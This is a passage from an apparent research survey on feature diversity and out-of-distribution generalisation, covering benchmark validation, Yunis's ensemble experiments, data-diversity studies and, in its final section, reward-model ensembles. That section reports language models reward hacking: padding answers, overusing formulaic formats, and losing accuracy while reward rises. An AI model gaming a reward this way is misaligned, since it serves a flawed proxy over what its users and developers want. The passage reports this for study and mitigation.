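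*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a reason that specialised methods do better on Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds than on DomainBed's photographs. In those three datasets, the spurious signal is simple and changes a lot, which makes it easier to find and remove. Many of the shifts in DomainBed are subtler and affect many aspects of an image at once. A small training set can also make a method look much more useful than it would be with more data. On one version of Coloured MNIST with 500 training examples, ERM scored 69%, IRM 72% and a model trained on grey images 82%. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 90%, 91% and 93%.

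Results also depend on how researchers choose the settings and the final model. DomainBed provides three ways to do this:

- **Training-domain validation** uses held-out data from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains on all but one of the training domains and tests on the remaining one, taking each in turn.
- **Test-domain validation** uses labelled data from the test domain, which would not be available in practice.

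On Coloured MNIST, either kind of validation on the training domains would favour a model that uses colour, while validation on the test domain would favour one that uses shape. The choice of validation data can therefore reverse the ranking of the same models. Similarly, whether JTT outperformed DivDis on CelebA depended on how Lee and colleagues chose JTT's settings.

Selecting models on test-domain data can also produce large gains when results vary between runs. In Zhang and Bottou's Camelyon17 experiment, the scores of single networks varied so much that the best of 20 would average about 18 points above the mean, assuming a normal distribution. Combining the features of 20 networks produced a smaller gain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit each method to 20 attempts on the test domain and disallow early stopping, which reduces the advantage but does not remove it. They do not consider test-domain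 selection a valid way to benchmark methods.

Using only ID data has the opposite problem because, as Teney and colleagues point out, a study that keeps only the models with the best ID accuracy cannot show that some of the discarded models do better after a shift. To test feature diversity fairly, researchers therefore have to specify what information about the new distribution is available and give every method the same information.

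### Shape, texture and effective robustness

Benchmarks are more informative about features when the shift changes a known kind of feature, such as texture in ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues found much higher effective robustness on ImageNet-R than on ImageNetV2. A combination of two methods that alter the training images gained 11.2 points, and one adversarially trained network gained 22.7. On ImageNetV2, a model's resistance to adversarial alterations was almost uncorrelated with its effective robustness (a correlation of −0.05). These results make sense if such training reduces reliance on texture, which helps when texture changes and matters little when it stays the same. But the experiments did not measure which features the networks used.

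In 2019 work cited by Jain and colleagues, Geirhos and others trained networks on stylised images to suppress texture and found that this could make them more robust to common image corruptions. Similar training helped only a little on ImageNet-R in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, so the benefit does not carry over fully to other shifts. A model that relies on shape instead of texture also uses different features, but not necessarily more of them.

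Jain and colleagues' experiments show a limit of effective robustness as a measure. On CIFAR-10, the final network from their co-training method reached 74.3% accuracy when one of the two models used edges and the other used small patches, but 65.1% when both were ordinary networks. The test images came from the training distribution, so ID accuracy improved. Effective robustness subtracts the improvement in accuracy after a shift that the line predicts from such a gain. A model can therefore benefit from extra features and be more accurate after a shift, yet still have an effective robustness of zero.

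The type of misleading feature also matters. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) distinguishes cues associated with one wrong class, such as a sea background for ships, from cues associated with several. Ensembles helped on images with the second, more ambiguous kind of cue, which fits the example of the brown dog on grass.

### When pretraining covers the test distribution

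ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test a network on unfamiliar styles if it has seen only ImageNet photographs. A model pretrained on images from across the web has probably seen many paintings and sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that such training data may include the domains that these test sets were meant to hold out. A high score may then reflect ordinary generalisation to a familiar style, or it may mean that the varied data taught the model more features, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

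Teney and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes CLIP's robustness to the distribution of its training data rather than its size. *Accuracy on the Line* gives a smaller example of how the content of the data might matter. Pretraining on ImageNet changed the relation between ID and OOD accuracy for images from wildlife cameras, but not for satellite images. The paper suggests that ImageNet's varied viewpoints may teach features that help with a new camera angle, while satellites always photograph the ground from above. If this conjecture is right, broader features helped with the shift that required them.

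Web-scale pretraining also makes it harder to say what counts as in-distribution. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, without further training, on the subsets OODSelect had found. The correlation between accuracy on the original ID data and accuracy on these subsets was now positive, ranging from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. They warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because the models had not been explicitly trained on either set. Both may have been out-of-distribution for the models, or both may have been in their web data.

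DomainBed has a milder version of this problem because its networks for photographic datasets start from ImageNet weights. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of domain generalisation does not address pretrained weights, which may leak information about the test domain.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the older test sets. In 2026, Leng and colleagues reported results on Camelyon17, and Zhang, Li and colleagues tested CLIP on shifted versions of ImageNet. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that large gaps remain on the natural shifts in WILDS, even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks. It also describes NICO++, a collection of 200,000 images whose makers found that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

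Choosing a model without labels from the new distribution is also still difficult. *ODP Bench* (2025) compares methods that estimate a model's OOD accuracy without such labels. Most did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts, so they are not yet reliable for choosing between models that rely on different features.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests whether training on many kinds of spurious correlation helps vision-language models handle new ones. The researchers fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on mixtures of ordinary examples and examples with misleading cues, and held out 20% of the correlation types for testing. As the share of misleading examples in training rose, both models became more accurate on the unseen types but less accurate on ordinary examples. This may be because they learned to use obvious cues less, even when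 those cues were reliable. A benchmark that tests only one shortcut would miss both this loss and the Whac-a-Mole effect, in which correcting one shortcut amplifies another.

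## Feature diversity in language models and reward models

Almost all the evidence comes from image classifiers and may not apply to language models. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from tens of thousands of possibilities. Many tokens are unpredictable, so the loss stays well above zero and continues to provide a training signal. Gradient starvation might therefore be weaker than in classifiers, but a single training run may still miss some useful features.

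Yunis ran one line of experiments, starting with MNIST-CIFAR and moving to ImageNet and then language modelling. In this section, feature diversity means how much the features of separately trained models differ, not how diverse the training data is.

### Blocking the directions an earlier network used

A weight matrix can be written as W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The layer measures how far its input points along each direction vᵢ, and σᵢ determines how strongly that measurement affects the output. Yunis found that a few of the σᵢ grow much larger than the rest during training, so he treats the directions that go with them as the network's most important features. His method prevents later networks from using them:

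1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. For every layer except the last, collect the three directions vᵢ with the largest σᵢ as the columns of a matrix V.
3. Start again from new random weights. At each step, remove any component along the collected directions by multiplying the weights and their gradients by I − VVᵀ.
4. Add the new network's top directions to V and repeat, for up to 50 rounds.

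Morwani and colleagues had projected only the inputs, whereas this method projects the weights of nearly every layer.

The first test used a small fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR, where the digit and the vehicle each determine the label. Yunis replaced either the digit or the vehicle in each test image with one from the other class. In early rounds, swapping the digit made the network misclassify almost every image, and swapping the vehicle made almost no difference. In late rounds, swapping the vehicle raised the error rate above 60%, while swapping the digit had little effect. The method made networks use the vehicle without any information about which feature to avoid.

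Two alternatives failed. The first treated all of a layer's weights as one long vector and kept new updates perpendicular to the old ones. With so many dimensions, it is easy to meet this constraint without learning anything new. The second was Muon, an optimiser that gives weaker directions a larger share of each update.

The late networks still fitted the training images but made more mistakes on ordinary test images. They had largely switched from using the digit to using the vehicle, instead of using both, so someone with only ordinary validation data would choose an early network. A linear probe on the middle layers of five late networks identified the vehicle with 69.3% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for five early ones. This is weak evidence of better features, because the standard deviation for the late networks was 3.9 points.

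### From ImageNet to CIFAR-100

Yunis next trained ResNet-18s on small ImageNet pictures and tested their frozen features with a linear probe on CIFAR-100. He concatenated the features of the ten networks in each ensemble.

| Networks | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% ± 0.6 |
| Ten networks with different random seeds | 29.8% ± 0.4 |
| Ten networks trained with the projection method | 30.4% ± 0.3 |
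| Ten networks trained with a penalty on similar representations | 35.7% ± 0.3 |

The ten small networks had about 110 million parameters in total and the wide one had 181 million. The result agrees with Zhang and Bottou's, although the probe also received 2.5 times as many features from the ten networks as from the wide one.

The projection method gained almost nothing over random seeds, probably because perpendicular directions can carry the same information. Suppose one network's direction is a 1 followed by a hundred entries of 0.1, and a second network's is a 1 followed by a hundred entries of −0.1. Their dot product is 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0, so they are perpendicular. But if the last hundred inputs are usually close to zero, both directions mostly measure the first input. A network can also compute the same features in a different order, and the next layer can adjust for the change.

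A better penalty would ignore such rearrangements. Yunis used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), an existing measure of how similarly two networks represent the same examples. Let X and Y contain the two networks' features for one batch, with a row for each image and a column for each feature, and subtract each column's mean. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With one feature per network, this is the squared correlation between them. Suppose the first network's feature has the values (1, 1, −1, −1) on four images. If the second network's feature is (−2, −2, 2, 2), CKA is 1, because the second feature is only a rescaled copy. If it is (1, −1, 1, −1), CKA is 0. If the second network computes both (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), CKA is 0.71. (The thesis prints XYᵀ where the standard formula has XᵀY. With one row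 per image, that version would change when the features were reordered, contrary to the accompanying text.)

The first network trains normally. Each later network minimises its ordinary loss plus γ times its CKA (a measure of representational similarity) with an earlier network, averaged over several layers. The earlier network is drawn at random for each batch. This raised accuracy by 5.9 points compared with using different random seeds, with the same number of networks and features.

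The size of that gain may not be typical. To save time, Yunis used only ten of ImageNet's thousand classes. Telling ten classes apart may require few features, which leaves more features for a penalty to recover. He also reports the best result after trying different layers and values of γ.

### Language models trained on simple stories

Yunis trained small transformers on BabiStories, a set of simple stories, and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia, which shares much of the vocabulary but covers different topics. He averaged the predicted probabilities of six networks and compared the result with one network three times as wide. The ensemble did slightly worse on new stories but better on Wikipedia, so ensembles can also have an advantage on a task that doesn't involve retraining a classifier. The thesis gives no figure for the wider network, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

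He then tried to improve on random seeds. The scores are cross-entropies on Wikipedia, so lower is better.

| How the later networks differ from ordinary training | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Random seed only | 7.68 |
| Penalty on similar representations (CKA, five versions) | 7.69 to 7.72 |
| Reward for different predictions (three versions) | 7.66 to 7.69 |
| More weight on tokens an earlier network predicted badly (two versions) | 7.65 to 7.66 |
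| More weight on tokens where an earlier network was uncertain (two versions) | 7.65 |

No method clearly beat random seeds. The best scores were only 0.03 lower than those from random seeds, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03, and they came from the best of many settings. The thesis also appears to give two scores for the same ensembles, 7.65 in one comparison and 7.68 in another, a difference as large as the best methods' improvement over random seeds.

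The test may be too hard to be informative. Assuming natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 7.68 is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 2,200 tokens. When predictions are this poor, an ensemble can lower the loss just by being less confident, so its advantage over the wider network may not come from additional features.

Yunis uses gradients to explain why the CKA penalty failed. At each layer, the gradient of the ordinary loss shows how the representation would have to change to improve the prediction. In the image classifiers, the penalty made both the representations and these gradients less similar between networks. In the language models, it made only the representations less similar. He concludes that the language models satisfied the penalty by rearranging their representations while behaving much as before. He suggests that language modelling uses most of a network's capacity,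 leaving little room for a different solution.

This does not explain why the methods based on predictions also failed, since they act on behaviour directly. Yunis offers other reasons. Rewarding different predictions encourages a network to differ from the earlier one even when the earlier one was right, which resembles the problem Abe and colleagues found in large classifiers. Some badly predicted tokens cannot be learned, so giving them extra weight does not help. He suspects progress depends on finding subsets of the training data that lead networks to different solutions without introducing new spurious correlations.

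### Diverse data instead of diverse features

Varying the training data can improve out-of-distribution accuracy without making a model use more features, so such an improvement does not necessarily show that using more features helps. For example, if cows appear against every kind of background, the background no longer predicts the label, and the model may rely on the animal alone.

Behnia and colleagues used artificial sequences of facts and templates to vary the diversity of the data independently of its quantity. Each of 100 facts appeared in one of the ten templates in the least diverse setting and in nine in the most diverse. Every fact and every template occurred about equally often in all settings, so only the combinations changed.

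Every model eventually recalled the facts perfectly in familiar templates. When each fact had appeared in only one or two templates, longer training usually did not fix the failures in new ones. But when facts occupied the same positions in every template, which made them easy to find, low diversity only delayed learning slightly. After 3,000 training steps, intermediate diversity gave the best recall, and the most diverse data caught up only with longer training.

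Behnia and colleagues took a model trained with nine templates per fact, froze everything except its output layer, and retrained that layer on data with only one template per fact. The model still generalised perfectly. When they also continued training the rest of the model on the one-template data, performance fell. Varied data had therefore produced features that the output layer could use even when it was retrained on narrow data, but further training on narrow data damaged those features. The features may have been better because they separated facts from their surroundings more cleanly, not because there were more of them.

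In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared variety with quantity in a more practical setting. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on worked examples of tasks that require software tools. In one series of runs, they kept the number of examples at 12,000 and increased the number of tools. In the other, they used only web search and browsing, and increased the number of examples. The average below is over ten test scores.

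| Fine-tuning data | Average | Web research (GAIA) | Medical records | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 22.4% | 38.4% | 10.8% |
| 12,000 examples, 174 tools | 21.9% | 32.0% | 38.8% | 10.9% |
| 12,000 examples, 373 tools | 29.9% | 50.5% | 47.6% | 12.5% |
| 12,000 examples, 2 tools | 21.5% | 38.1% | 22.9% | 4.4% |
| 48,000 examples, 2 tools | 22.7% | 47.8% | 29.7% | 4.2% |

Training on more tools raised the average score by 8 points, while training on four times as many examples raised it by about 1. On web research, where search and browsing are the right tools, the model trained on the larger set with fewer tools did almost as well as the one trained on the varied set. On medical records and software repair, training on fewer tools made the model worse than it was before fine-tuning.

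Part of the benefit came from covering subjects that appear in the tests, since the 373 tools included medical and financial ones. They included no software-repair tools, and on software repair the gain over the original model was only 1.7 points. The comparison may also understate the value of more examples. Every run lasted 300 steps, and if each step used 64 examples, as in the main experiment, a run processed at most 19,200 of the 48,000.

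In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated existing examples instead of adding new kinds. They first trained a very small language model briefly on 262,000 mathematics problems and recorded how its loss on each problem changed. They classed the roughly 38% that the model learned slowly as hard, and duplicated them before fine-tuning larger models. The idea is that quickly learned problems contain easy features, so repeating the others should reduce simplicity bias.

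| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random problems repeated | Easy problems repeated | Hard problems repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5% | 54.2% | 53.0% | 55.7% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 28.2% | 28.3% | 26.6% | 30.0% |

The controls used the same number of repeated problems, so extra training does not explain the gain. But the reported gains are averages over six tests, and Gangavarapu and colleagues describe only three as containing tasks different from those in the training data. Repeating hard problems raised the average on those three by 0.4 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama, compared with 2.1 and 3.5 points on the other three. Only one of the four models tested gained more than a point on the unfamiliar tasks.

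The link to features is also indirect. The paper proves that, in a simplified attention model that learns linear regression, an optimiser that uses more computation learns features at more even speeds than ordinary gradient descent does. The experiments on mathematics problems measured accuracy, not features, and hard problems may simply be more useful to train on.

### Reward models that make the same mistakes

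Training a language model with a reward model changes the distribution of answers that the reward model has to score. A reward model scores a language model's answers, usually after learning from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, or generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods favour answers that the reward model scores too highly. For example, if people tended to prefer the longer answers in the training pairs, the reward model may treat length as a sign of quality, and the language model will learn to pad its answers, which is a form of reward hacking.

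An ensemble of reward models is a natural defence against reward hacking if its members rely on different features. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering requests helpfully, and writing factually accurate summaries of news articles. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, producing 25 reward models per task at each size.

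The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on the Reddit and helpfulness tasks. The reward models disagreed more after a language model was trained against one of them. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often and tended to overrate the same answers. This matches the pattern in image classifiers, where combining networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model helps little.

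Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and combined their scores in several ways. One method subtracts the standard deviation from the mean, which penalises disagreement. If four models score an answer 3 and the fifth scores it −2, the mean and standard deviation are both 2, so the combined score is 0. If all five score it 2, the combined score is 2. Methods based on the median or minimum need an extra step because preference data determine only the difference between two answers' scores, so each model could add its own constant to every score for a prompt. The researchers therefore added a small penalty during training to keep the scores centred near zero.

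Ensembles of reward models were less prone to reward hacking than single reward models. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, but neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. In these cases all the ensemble members made similar errors, so subtracting the standard deviation of their scores from the reward could not help.

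Averaging reward models cannot remove the errors they share. Suppose each model's score is the true quality plus a shared error with variance s² and an independent error with variance v². The average of n models then has an error variance of s² + v²/n, which never falls below s². Averaging can even make exploitation of the shared error more reliable. If a concise answer deserves 1 point and a padded one deserves 0, but every reward model gives the padded answer 2 extra points for length, a single noisy model will sometimes score the concise answer higher by chance, while a large ensemble will almost always score the padded one higher.

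Two theoretical papers generalise parts of this argument. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a language model trained on an imperfect reward also performs well on the true one if the two rewards are close enough on the original model's answers. It uses this result to derive how quickly averaging helps as the ensemble grows. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes shared errors that can change which answer is chosen from those that cannot. If every evaluator adds 5 points to all answers to one prompt, the highest-scoring answer stays the same. Adding 2 points only to long answers can change the choice, and averaging does not remove this error because every evaluator makes it.

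The most diverse ensembles take the most compute because each member needs its own pretraining. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several designs that need less compute, including one model with several output layers, sets of small trainable additions to one model, and averaged weights. It reports that the small additions worked better against reward hacking than separate output layers did. But methods that start from one pretrained model don't remove its errors, the weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues identified in ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds.

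Combining models from different developers avoids a shared pretraining run, but it has not been enough either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a language model on school mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the average log-probability that four models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, assigned to "Yes" when asked to judge its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising. One evaluator was the model being trained, so changes in its judgement may have contributed, but the other three were frozen and did not prevent the decline.
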